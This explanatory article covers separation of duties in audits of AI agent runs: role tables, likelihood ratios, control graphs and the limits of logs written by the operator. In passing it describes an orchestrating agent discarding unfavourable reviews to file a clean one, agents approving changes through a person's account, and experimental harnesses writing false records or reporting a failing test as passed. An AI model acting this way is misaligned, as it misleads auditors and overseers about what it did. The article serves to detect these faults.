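# Separation of duties in AI run audits: which role combinations weaken the evidence

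## The four roles and what makes a run record count as evidence

Separation of duties means dividing work among several people so that no one of them controls all of it. Companies use it for payments, banks for transfers, and software teams for changes to live systems. An error or theft is then less likely to get through, because a second person would have to miss it or go along with it. Separation also gives an outsider who later reads the records more reason to believe them, because they don't all come from one person.

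An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and acts on other systems along the way, for instance by editing files or sending email. Records of this work matter a good deal because someone who had no part in the task, such as a customer disputing an invoice or an outside auditor, may later want proof that the agent did it properly. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. These logs will provide some of the necessary records, but as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

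### Who does what in a run

Suppose a firm works out sales tax on each line of an invoice, rounds each amount to the penny and adds up the results. With tax at 20%, three items at 99p are taxed 20p each, or 60p in total. Tax on the total price of £2.97 would be 59p. The finance department wants tax calculated on the total instead, so a developer tells an agent to change the billing script. The agent edits the script and runs the firm's test suite, which passes. A second developer reads the change and writes down what she finds. The head of billing then lets the new script go live.

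A *run* is one bounded piece of work by an AI system. Here it is the agent's work from the instruction to the finished script, but it can also be an evaluation of a model or a scientific experiment. The *run record* is everything the firm keeps about the run that an auditor can later examine. Here that means the agent's log, the changed file, the test results, the second developer's notes and the approval. Four roles and one object produce that record.

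| | Definition | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or agent that carries out the run | The agent, under the developer who instructed it |
| Implementer | The person or agent that builds the code or system that the run uses or produces | The agent, for the new script; the finance systems team, for the test suite |
| Reviewer | The party that examines the run and reports what it finds | The second developer |
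| Approver | The party with authority to accept or refuse the run or its result | The head of billing |
| Verifier (a thing, not a role) | The test, script or grader that decides whether a result passes | The test suite |

One party can fill more than one role, and several can share a role, as they do the implementer's here. The agent both carried out the run and wrote the script, which is normal for a code change. In an evaluation, different teams more often do these two jobs, with one building the test environment and another setting an agent to work in it.

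The unit that counts for evidence is the *party*, meaning whoever controls a role. If the first developer had opened another agent session and told it to review the change, the firm would still have had only one party, even with two agents and possibly two accounts.

A run record also differs from a description of how runs are supposed to go. The firm's code repository may have a rule that every change needs a review, but the rule does not establish that anybody reviewed this change. Zhao similarly says that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a run record shows what it did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the record of an agent's action connect the original request, the permissions and policy in force, the tool call, the data touched, the time, and any validation or escalation. It also recommends against using the word "verified" without stating the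 validator, the source of the evidence, how independent the validator was of the agent that acted, and the rule for when checking stopped.

### Where the separation comes from

Accountants separate duties mainly to protect money. The standard text for US federal agencies is the Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. According to GAO, agencies have had to follow this edition since fiscal year 2026. The Green Book tells managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting, so that one person can approve a payment, another holds the cash, and a third keeps the books.

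A cashier who also keeps the ledger can pocket a payment and write an entry that hides the loss. If someone else keeps the ledger, the theft leaves a mismatch between the ledger and the cash. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, a guide for local governments, gives the example of Robert, an employee who may handle cash but cannot adjust the accounting records or move funds between accounts. The colleagues who do those tasks never handle customers' payments. Iowa State University's *Segregation of Duties* policy states that no individual should be in a position to initiate, approve and review the same action, which is closer to the situation in an agent run.

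The three accounting functions apply fairly well to the billing change. The agent has custody because it holds the credentials to alter the script, and the head of billing has authority. But an agent often writes the log of its own work, which gives it both custody and record-keeping, like the cashier with the ledger. For changes to information technology, GAO expects a formal process in which people authorise, document, test and independently review each change.

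Banks use a narrower form of separation of duties called *maker-checker*, or the four-eyes principle. One employee enters a transaction and a second must confirm it before it goes through. Guidance on the Reserve Bank of India's website treats the wider rule, appropriate segregation of duties with no conflicting responsibilities for staff, as a condition of effective internal control in a bank. Maker-checker is strong because the checker can veto a transaction, but the rule alone does not ensure that the checker examines it carefully.

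Computing has a similar principle, separation of privilege, which holds that a sensitive action should need more than one key. It appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list of security principles, to which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) traces current designs for controlling agents. *ContextNest* (2026) recently applied the principle in a scheme for managing the documents that AI agents rely on. In its governed mode, whoever writes a version of a document cannot also publish it, even if they have a reviewer's rank. The server enforces this rule, so tampering with the user interface does not bypass it.

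Auditors also worry about the quality of a judgement. The 2025 edition of the international code of ethics for accountants, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), sorts threats to an accountant's principles into five categories. One is the *self-review threat*, the danger that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment" or piece of work on which the accountant now relies. The earlier work may be the accountant's own or that of someone else in the same firm. The code treats self-interest as a separate category, so a self-review threat can arise without bad faith. An honest developer who misread the finance department's request when writing the script may well misread it again when checking the script.

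The same code divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind is freedom from influences that compromise judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would be likely to conclude that someone's integrity or objectivity had suffered. The reader of a run record is in much the same position as that third party, able to find out whether the second developer wrote the code she was reviewing but unable to inspect her state of mind from the file.

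### How much a clean report proves

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, criticize professional codes for treating independence as a yes-or-no property of people and money, and argue that for agents it should be graded. Evidence is also a matter of degree. The *evidentiary value* of a record is how far it should change the belief of someone who does not already trust the people who made it. The condition about trust matters because the head of billing may know from experience that the second developer is careful, but an outside auditor does not.

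An agent can't fill that gap by vouching for itself either. For this reason, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) separates explanation from evidence and says that an agent's account of why its action was safe should point to things others can inspect independently, such as the changed lines, logs and test results.

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on evidentiary value. For a clean report, meaning one that finds no fault, it is

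likelihood ratio = (chance of a clean report if the run was sound) ÷ (chance of a clean report if the run was faulty)

If 100 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and a reviewer gives a clean report to every sound run and to 10% of faulty ones, the reviewer issues 900 clean reports on sound runs and 10 on faulty ones. A run with a clean report therefore has a 10 in 910 chance of being faulty, about 1.1%. Calculating with odds gives the same result. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, so a clean report raises the odds that a run is sound from 9:1 to 90:1.

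If we change one assumption, so that faulty runs also always get a clean report, then all 1,000 runs pass, including the 100 faulty ones. The chance that a run with a clean report is faulty is 10%, the same as before the review. The ratio is 1, so the report gives no evidence about whether the run is faulty. The report could be worded identically to the one in the first case, but a reviewer in this position lets faulty runs through more often. To estimate how often, a reader has to know who the reviewer was and what they looked at.

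Most real reviews fall somewhere in between. A reviewer who misses half of all faulty runs gives a ratio of 2, and a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5.3%. This modest gain fits the remark in *Accountable partial understanding* that independence "need not be perfect to be useful". False alarms also lower the ratio. If the reviewer in the first case wrongly faulted a fifth of the sound runs, the ratio would drop from 10 to 8.

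The ratio is not the same as the final probability of a fault. Suppose a second firm has better agents, with only 1% of runs faulty, and a reviewer who passes everything. After a clean report there, the chance of a fault is 1%, slightly lower than the 1.1% at the first firm with its good reviewer. But the second firm's report contributed nothing to that figure, which depends entirely on the belief that its agents rarely go wrong. The record gives a sceptic no reason to accept that belief.

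These percentages are illustrative, and people seldom know the real ones, but the reasoning still works with rough estimates. It helps explain why, as *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns, evidence is weaker when the working agents, the logging, the cryptographic keys and the audit assessment are all in one trust domain, meaning under the same control. Anything that corrupts the work can then corrupt the evidence too, so faulty runs get clean reports more often and the ratio moves closer to 1.

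"Sound" also needs a fixed meaning before an audit can start. Zhao wants a claim about an agent to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "The billing change is fine" does not meet that standard. "Every invoice in March carries tax on its total, rounded once" comes much closer, and somebody could check it against the invoices.

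### What a review, an approval and a test each add

A review is a second observation. The second developer examines a script she didn't write and may notice that it rounds refunds the wrong way. Her report can shift an outsider's belief about the script even if she has no power to stop the change, and the likelihood ratio measures the size of that shift.

An approval is a decision by someone able to refuse. Even if the head of billing doesn't read code, their approval shows that someone with authority over billing accepted the change, and it gives the firm someone to hold responsible. It is much weaker evidence that the tax is calculated correctly, unless the approver also checked the calculation.

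An approval record may not show whether a person or an agent made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where coding agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account on GitHub, a site where software teams store and review code. GitHub records an approval's account, revision, state and time. The lead had made the decision behind some of these approvals and had left others to the agents, but neither GitHub nor the lead recorded which were which. The paper therefore treats reviewing the code, deciding to accept it and submitting the approval as separate steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

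A verifier is a test against a requirement. For the billing script, a test might input three items at 99p and check that the tax is 59p. The old script fails this test and the new one passes. The result is evidence only about what the test exercises, so a suite with no refunds provides none about refunds. Anyone with the script and the test can rerun it and get the same answer, or break the script on purpose and see whether the test fails, which they can't do with another person's reading of the code.

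Merging roles can therefore weaken the record in different ways. If the operator also reviews the run, the record has no independent second observation, however much text appears under the heading "review", and the operator may overlook the same things again. If the operator also approves the run, the record lacks a second decision, though a separate reviewer's findings keep their value. If the implementer writes the verifier, the test may repeat the implementer's misreading of the requirement, so a pass is weaker evidence, but outsiders can still examine the test and try it on scripts they know to be wrong.

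Even a fully independent record can be wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that an audit with a high grade for independence and a bad design produces "only well-attested irrelevance". They cite a monitoring service that took digital fingerprints of public web pages. For 74 addresses, the instrument had stopped reading at exactly its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of such a page could be correct and properly signed but still be evidence about only the first part of the page. The billing equivalent is a conscientious outside reviewer who receives the domestic invoices and never learns that there are foreign ones.

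A run with merged roles can still be sound. A developer who writes, tests, reviews and approves a script alone may have calculated the tax correctly. In the worked case, nine runs in ten were sound before any review, and they remain sound even if the operator signs every form. But the auditor cannot tell from the file which runs are unsound.

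## Finding out who held each role

The file on a run mostly contains the names of accounts, but roles belong to parties, so an auditor has to work back from the accounts to whoever controlled them. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every act in the run.
2. For each act, name the account, the agent session, the model and the person whose instruction stood behind it.
3. Draw who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each agent and account.
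4. Merge everything that has the same controller.
5. Fill in a table of roles.

Suppose the firm with the billing script now wants refunds to follow the same rule as sales, with tax calculated on the total. The developer gives the job to an orchestrating agent, which splits tasks among other agents. The orchestrator starts a coding agent, which edits the script and runs the test suite. When the suite passes, the orchestrator starts a review agent, which reports no faults through its own account, billing-review. The head of billing then approves the change. An outsider looking at the firm's code platform would see three accounts and might assume three people took part.

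### Listing the acts

An act belongs on the list if it could have altered the result or the record of it. That includes acts that leave little trace in the finished script, such as writing a brief, discarding a review or changing the setting that controls who may approve.

| Act | Account | Session | Model | Instruction came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test suite (before the run) | Finance systems team | None | None | Finance systems team |
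| Request the refund change | Developer | None | None | Developer |
| Write the coding brief | Developer | Orchestrator | Model A | Developer |
| Edit the script and run the tests | Developer | Coding agent | Model A | Developer, through the orchestrator |
| Choose the reviewer and write its brief | Developer | Orchestrator | Model A | Developer |
| Review the script and post the report | billing-review | Review agent | Model A | Developer, through the orchestrator |
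| Approve the change | Head of billing | None found | None found | Head of billing, by their own statement |

The code platform supplies the account names, and the agents' transcripts supply the sessions and models. An auditor should collect the transcripts early because some tools don't keep them for long. Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, according to Manji. The last column is the hardest to fill in. If nothing shows whose decision an act was, as with the approvals at Bashi AI, the auditor should write "unknown". The auditor should also not count an unknown party as independent, following the rule that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to auditors.

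### Drawing the control graph

A control graph has a point for each person, organisation, account and agent, and an arrow from one point to another wherever the first has some control over the second. The auditor finds the arrows by asking four questions about each agent.

| | Who deploys it? | Who pays? | Who hosts the session? | Who can instruct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Developer | Firm | Developer, on a laptop | Developer |
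| Coding agent | Orchestrator | Firm | Developer, on the same laptop | Orchestrator and developer |
| Review agent | Orchestrator | Firm | Developer, on the same laptop | Orchestrator and developer |

Whoever deploys a review agent chooses its model and standing instructions, and whoever hosts it may be able to read its credentials or change its files. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an auditing agent may lack independence even when the organisation behind it is independent. The agent may run on the audited company's infrastructure, hold that company's credentials, or be open to steering through the output of its tools.

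The auditor then follows the arrows back from the orchestrator, the coding agent, the review agent and the billing-review account. All four lead to the developer, so the auditor counts them as one party. That party instructed all three agent sessions, which also used the same model.

The auditor can count a party and its controller as one if the controller can decide what that party does or reports in this particular run. This test is more useful than tracing every link of pay or supply, which would leave one party in every run, because the firm pays everybody and one company may supply the model to half the industry. The developer and the review agent count as one party because the developer can tell the agent to look only at spelling, and it will probably do so. The firm and the head of billing remain separate because the head can still refuse a change today, even though the firm could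 dismiss them. Two parties that share a model also remain separate, although their agents may miss the same faults.

Who employs each person still matters to some readers. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest is an organisation that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. The firm's internal auditor can reasonably count the developer and the head of billing as two parties, but a customer disputing a refund may prefer to treat the whole firm as one. The auditor should therefore write on the role table which reader it is for.

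### Why choosing the reviewer gives control over the review

The orchestrator decided what the review agent would look at and what question it would answer. This holds even if the reviewer started with an empty memory, had its own account and never saw the coding agent's reasoning, though those precautions may stop some mistakes from carrying over. If the orchestrator asks whether the script runs and the tests pass, the reviewer can truthfully answer yes even when the script taxes refunds wrongly. The same model may well find the fault if the orchestrator gives it the finance department's request and asks for a refund that the script taxes wrongly.

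Whoever starts the reviews can also choose which one to keep. Suppose a review agent gives a clean report to every sound change and to half of the faulty ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. The orchestrator may start up to three fresh reviews and file the first clean report. If the reviews make their mistakes independently, all three will find the fault in a faulty change one time in eight. The other 87.5% of the time, the faulty change gets a clean report, so the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.875, or about 1.14. The filed report is then very weak evidence that the change is sound, even though each review is as accurate as before, so the list of acts should include discarded reviews.

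An operator has less control over a human reviewer than over an AI one, because a colleague can ask for the original request, look beyond the brief or refuse to sign. But the operator can still choose a colleague who approves everything, so the role table has a separate column for who chose and briefed each role-holder.

| Role | Account in the record | Controlling party | Chosen and briefed by |
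|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Developer | Developer | Finance department, which asked for the change |
| Implementer of the script | Developer | Developer | Developer, through the orchestrator |
| Implementer of the test suite | Finance systems team | Finance systems team | Its own manager |
| Reviewer | billing-review | Developer | Developer, through the orchestrator |
| Approver | Head of billing | Head of billing | Finance director, as a standing appointment |

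The developer appears as the controlling party for both the operator and the reviewer. If the head of billing had assigned a reviewer from a rota, using a brief written before the run, the operator could not have chosen the reviewer or the question. GitHub already merges parties in this way when someone asks its coding agent for a change. Manji notes that the person's approval then does not count towards the required reviews.

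### Static, dynamic and per-object rules

The auditor can now compare the role table with the rule that the firm claims to follow. "Separation of duties" is too vague for this comparison. Simon and Zurko (1997) examined how people had used the term and found no single accepted meaning, as they report in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*. *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty* (2008) credits them with a comprehensive classification of the kinds of conflict. Three common rules differ in how far a conflict extends.

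Under a *static* rule, no party may ever hold both roles. A developer who operates billing runs could never review one, even a colleague's. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) points out that an auditor can check a static rule from the list of who has which role, without looking at any of the work.

A *dynamic* rule stops a party from holding both roles in the same run but lets them swap roles in the next. It suits a small team in which everyone writes and reviews. However, compliance becomes clear only as the work goes on, and the system has to check the user's identity as well as the role.

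A *per-object* rule forbids a party from doing two of the listed actions on the same item, such as a file or a payment. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (2015) describes a version in which the system refuses a user's request if it has already authorised that user to do a different listed action on the same object. Suppose the developer writes the refund code in Monday's run and a colleague tidies the same file in Tuesday's. A dynamic rule would let the developer review Tuesday's run, including their own refund code, but a per-object rule on the file would prevent this. After a year, however, the per-object rule might bar everyone on a small team from reviewing the file. The firm could apply the rule to each version of the file instead, but then the developer could review Tuesday's version.

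Much of the theory concerns *role-based access control*, in which a computer system gives people permissions through job roles such as Finance. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, describes a gap in static rules that check only current permissions. Suppose Bob orders some goods, loses his permission to order, and then receives permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. The paper suggests clearing unfinished tasks from the system before removing a permission, or keeping a history of who did what on those tasks.

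They also criticise a constraint in the American standard for role-based access control, often called "dynamic separation of duty". The constraint stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in one session, but the user can close the session, open another in the other role and finish the task alone. With agents this takes seconds, and the orchestrator in the refund run did much the same when it started a new session for the review. A dynamic rule for agents should therefore apply to the party across the whole run.

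### The k-party rule

Li and colleagues also give a more general rule. If a sensitive task needs n permissions, no k−1 users together may hold all of them, so at least k users have to cooperate. In symbols, with the permissions p₁ to pₙ, the system is safe if, for every choice of k−1 users,

permissions(u₁) ∪ … ∪ permissions(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of {p₁, …, pₙ}

If k is the minimum number of people needed to complete a task, k = 2 means that nobody can complete it alone. An example with k = 3 is a company that wants at least three people involved in buying goods. The steps are placing the order, matching the invoice to it, checking the delivery and authorising payment. Alice can check deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and handle invoices. The two of them can complete a purchase without a third person, so the company breaks its own rule.

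In the refund run, the task needs permission to edit, review and approve. If the firm requires three parties, the run fails the rule, because the developer controls both editing and reviewing and needs only the head of billing to approve. Counting accounts instead of parties would make the run pass, because no two accounts have all three permissions. The run still meets a two-party rule, provided the developer's account cannot approve changes or turn off the approval requirement.

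Li and colleagues prove that checking the general rule is *coNP-complete*. To show that a company breaks the rule, someone only has to name a group that is too small and add up its permissions, which is quick. Showing that the company obeys it requires ruling out every such group, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. The proof relies on set covering, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a given number of sets from a collection can together cover every item on a list.

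This matters less for a run audit than it may seem, because the simple method becomes slow only as k grows. For k = 2, the auditor checks each party once. With 40 parties, the auditor checks 780 pairs for k = 3 and 658,008 groups of five for k = 6, which is still easy for a computer.

Companies often declare certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive and check that nobody holds both. Li and colleagues show that this check is quick, but that deciding whether the chosen pairs enforce the k-party rule is coNP-complete, even for k = 2. If one role carries every permission needed for the task, as an administrator's might, no exclusion between roles will help. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence of separation unless somebody has also examined what each role can do. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found the same level of difficulty in a newer model, next-generation access control. Under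 realistic assumptions their algorithm is much faster than trying every combination, but it ran close to its worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes.

### Two identities with one controller

All these rules assume that the system knows when two users are the same party. *ContextNest*, the document scheme in which the author of a version cannot publish it, shows what happens when it does not. Its rule is a per-object rule, with each version of a document as the object:

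publisher(v) ≠ author(v), for every version v

The rule is off by default, and while it is off, a new document is approved as soon as somebody creates it. The specification also doesn't require software that implements it to enforce the rule. An auditor should confirm that the rule was on before relying on it.

Even then, the server compares identities, which are typically email addresses. If a developer's coding agent writes a refund policy under one address and the same developer's review agent publishes it under another, the server accepts the publication because the addresses differ. This requires no impersonation or break-in. *ContextNest* also protects its history with cryptographic hashes that expose later tampering, but here they would only preserve an accurate record of two addresses, which a reader might mistake for two people. The scheme leaves the identity of agents to future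 work. It also records only one author per version, so an unlisted co-author could publish the text too.

The control graph suggests a stronger test:

controller(publisher(v)) ≠ controller(author(v))

Finding out who held each role requires a list of who controls each identity. Someone who isn't subject to the separation rule has to keep that list, or a developer who controls two agents could enter them under different names.

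### What account names show across many projects

Researchers who study public code often have little more than account names to identify who held each role. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) sorted 29,585 *pull requests* (proposals to merge a change into a project) from five AI coding tools into six classes, based on whether the initiator was a human or an agent and whether a human, an agent or no one merged the change. They treated the first account to commit code as the initiator and the account that merged the change as the approver. They counted an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and otherwise as a human.

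For Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, agents initiated at least 96% of the pull requests, but agent accounts merged fewer than 0.1%. For OpenAI's tools and Claude Code, humans initiated at least 95.6%. Chung and Hassan conclude that agents do much of the work while people keep almost all the authority to merge. The data are a snapshot, since 94% of the pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025. Manji notes that since September 2026, GitHub's Copilot reviewer has been able to give approvals that count towards the number a project requires.

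The classification is good evidence of which accounts acted, but weaker evidence of who held each role. An agent that works through a person's account counts as a human, so the coding agent in the refund run would count as a human initiator. Part of the difference between the tools may reflect whose account each one uses. Chung and Hassan note that when automation carries out a merge, the log records what executed it but not who decided on it. A change with a human initiator and a human approver may also have involved only one person, who merged their own work.

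Raida and Hou, at Rochester Institute of Technology, looked more directly at whether the roles overlapped. They sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by who reviewed them and who committed to them. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), usually one developer did both, and the rest of the project never saw the code. LeadDev reports that the same developer reviewed and modified the agent's work in 79% of agent pull requests, and that only one workflow in eight involved more than one person. A role table for a pull request in that 79% would list the same developer as reviewer and implementer.

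## What a log written by the operator can prove

An impartial auditor who receives only the operator's log still depends on the operator for every fact in it. Suppose a customer disputes a refund and the firm asks an outside accountant to examine the refund run. She has never met the developer, but the only account of the run she receives is the transcript on the developer's laptop. If the orchestrator discarded two unfavourable reviews and the transcript omits them, she will report a single clean review.

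Logs written by the operator are common because the program that drives an agent usually also records its work. This program, called a *harness*, sends messages to the model, runs the tools the model calls and saves a log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had no such record, and the other three kept logs that only the framework wrote. They call logs of this kind hearsay, after the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did. The operator starts the harness and can usually alter its files, so an auditor should treat the harness's log as the operator's own.

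### One log, two histories

Zhao proves that certain questions cannot be settled from a log written by the operator, however carefully someone reads it. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders, and the agent's log lists two emails, both with approvals. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same either way, so an auditor relying on it could be wrong whether they answer that the claim holds or that it fails. The only answer that can't be wrong is that the log is not enough to settle the question.

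A log that falls short of the strict standard in Zhao's proof may still have some value as evidence. A clean log has a likelihood ratio of 1 if the agent always leaves out unapproved emails, but 10 if it leaves out only one in ten. An outsider who has only the log cannot estimate how often the agent leaves them out.

### From a statement to a verdict

Zhao works through a longer version of the email example. A firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them, and it states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this until the firm fills in the four parts of a checkable claim mentioned earlier:

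1. The policy and its version. Version 3 of policy P-7 requires a *grant* for each external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that a separate authorisation server issues after a signed-in person approves it. It names the recipient and includes a *hash* of the attachment, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
2. The actions and period. The claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026.
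3. The records and their writers. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs each delivery. The auditor must be able to obtain all three.
4. The rule for deciding.

The rule has three possible verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one email broke the policy. If the breach is something missing, such as a grant, this verdict also requires the log that should contain it to be complete for that period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records capture every email and each email complies. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

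Zhao then applies the rule to five states of the evidence. The records are invented for teaching, and no agent was run.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email any domain and include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings contain no record of what the agent sent |
| B | An email of 4 March with matching entries in all three logs | This email complied, but the rest of March still needs checking |
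| C | An email of 6 March to a press address. The gateway delivered it and the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the complete grant log has no grant for it | The email broke the policy, which contradicts the claim |
| D | An email for which the agent's log names no grant. The server lost its own log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that passes its checks and lists three emails. The gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

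In state D, a grant may have existed and been lost with the server's log, so reporting a breach would be a mistake. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping.

One bad email contradicts the claim, but to support it the auditor would have to match every March delivery to a grant. An operator's log is therefore more useful as evidence against the operator than in its favour. In state C, the agent's own entry helps prove that it sent the email, and the operator had no obvious reason to invent that entry. The absence of bad entries proves much less. Zhao's proofs also make the charitable assumption that the operator may omit actions but never invents them.

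### Unaltered does not mean complete

Firms often defend a log as tamper-proof, usually meaning that it has a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But an operator who controls the whole log can hide an edit by rebuilding the chain, unless someone else holds a copy of a later hash. With that safeguard, the chain is good evidence that nobody has altered the entries since the operator wrote them (*integrity*), but not that the operator left nothing out (*completeness*).

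Dai and colleagues gave a coding tool called aider a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because it can detect only changes made after aider writes a record, and nobody had made any.

Logs also lose entries when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues found such gaps less often in other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from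 SWE-agent.

Several agents writing to one log can cause a different kind of loss. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that adds a line to a text file for every decision and action. The log was complete when the system handled its test cases one after another. When several writers added lines at the same time, with nothing to make them take turns, entries disappeared:

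| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost | Best likelihood ratio for a log with no bad entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 10.4 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 4.6 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 3.2 |

The last column is calculated from Jing's figures, assuming that a forbidden action leaves one entry and that entries are lost at random. With eight writers, that entry is lost 31.32% of the time, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.3132, or about 3.2, even if everyone involved is honest.

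Jing also found 12 damaged lines, which the software skipped without warning when it read the log. Adding a file lock, which makes writers take turns, and a safer way of saving each entry reduced the loss to zero in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing took all the measurements on one Windows 11 computer, so other systems may lose more or less. An orchestrator that starts several agents at once can easily create the same conditions, so an auditor should ask whether the orchestrator's log has a lock.

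An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with a list of events that it should contain. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* defines coverage as the number of expected events in the log divided by the total number expected. If the firm's workflow calls for 40 logged events in a run and the log contains 36 of them, coverage is 90%. The auditor must get the expected number from a source other than the log, because otherwise they would divide 36 by 36 and get 100% despite the four missing events. Even when coverage is correctly calculated as 100%, the log may still omit events that nobody expected.

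### Careful readers and second logs

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could spot a false record from its contents. They altered 115 records by removing, changing or adding a single item in each. They refined the alterations until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could identify the altered one no more often than by chance. They then showed each original and each altered copy on its own to three language models and to human volunteers, with three volunteers voting on each record.

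| Method | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged | Likelihood ratio when it flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Comparison with an outside log | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) | 33 |

The ratios are again calculated from the published percentages. The last row comes from a different set of runs, and its ratio of 33 is rough because it is based on only two misses, but the gap between it and the other rows is still very large. The models correctly named the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, so they were not generally poor at reading. But they overstated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

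The outside log came from a process that the harness could not control. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Dai and colleagues compared this log with the harness's record, using rules they had fixed before the runs. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside log, and had invented or changed anything that appeared only in its own record. The comparison also found SWE-agent tool calls missing from 15 records that nobody had altered.

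Logging the messages alone would not have been enough. In another experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failing test had passed and wrote the same false result in its record. The message log then contained the false result too. But the log of programs included the failure code the test had returned, which exposed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

A second log helps much less if the operator can rewrite it too, since the two logs may then agree only because the operator edited both. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. Not every provider keeps such copies. For small teams, *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* suggests separate keys, a read-only observer, an external audit service or a logging component that is technically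 isolated from the agents.

### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each record by whose tampering it would reveal. They use separate scales for who controls the auditor and for which components the auditor shares with the agent.

| Grade | Kind of record | Tampering it exposes | Tampering it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own narrative | None | Any |
| 1 | Logs kept by the provider of the agent | Changes by the agent | Changes by the operator, host or provider |
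| 2 | Signed entries in a log whose hash an outside witness holds | Also later changes by the operator, host or provider | Entries that the provider invented before the witness received the hash |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | Also entries invented in advance | A compromise of the hardware's own security |

Attested hardware runs a program in a protected part of the processor and issues a signed statement identifying the program's code. If a provider swapped in a program that writes false records, the hardware would issue a different statement.

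An audit's evidence is only as good as the weakest record its conclusion depends on. The transcript of the refund run is at most grade 1, because the developer can edit it. It drops to grade 0 if the coding agent also has permission to edit it. Storing the head of billing's approval more securely would not improve a conclusion that also depends on the transcript.

Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a case in which an agent checks invoices and an operator later rewrites the agent's list of exceptions. They calculate that an auditor who has only provider logs has no chance of finding the rewrite, even one who is appointed by a regulator and uses a different AI model. This result follows from their assumptions and does not measure any real audit. None of the four faults they studied required grade 3, which mattered only when they added a provider that invents records before a witness sees them. Most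 firms would therefore probably gain more by moving from grade 1 to grade 2.

A high grade does not show what a record covers. SWE-agent would lose the same tool calls inside attested hardware, because the hardware would still run the code that drops them. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to come with a separate statement of whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why. For the refund tests, the statement might be that all the tests finished, covered domestic refunds, and excluded foreign refunds because another system handles those. Without this statement, a record supports conclusions only about the part that someone observed.

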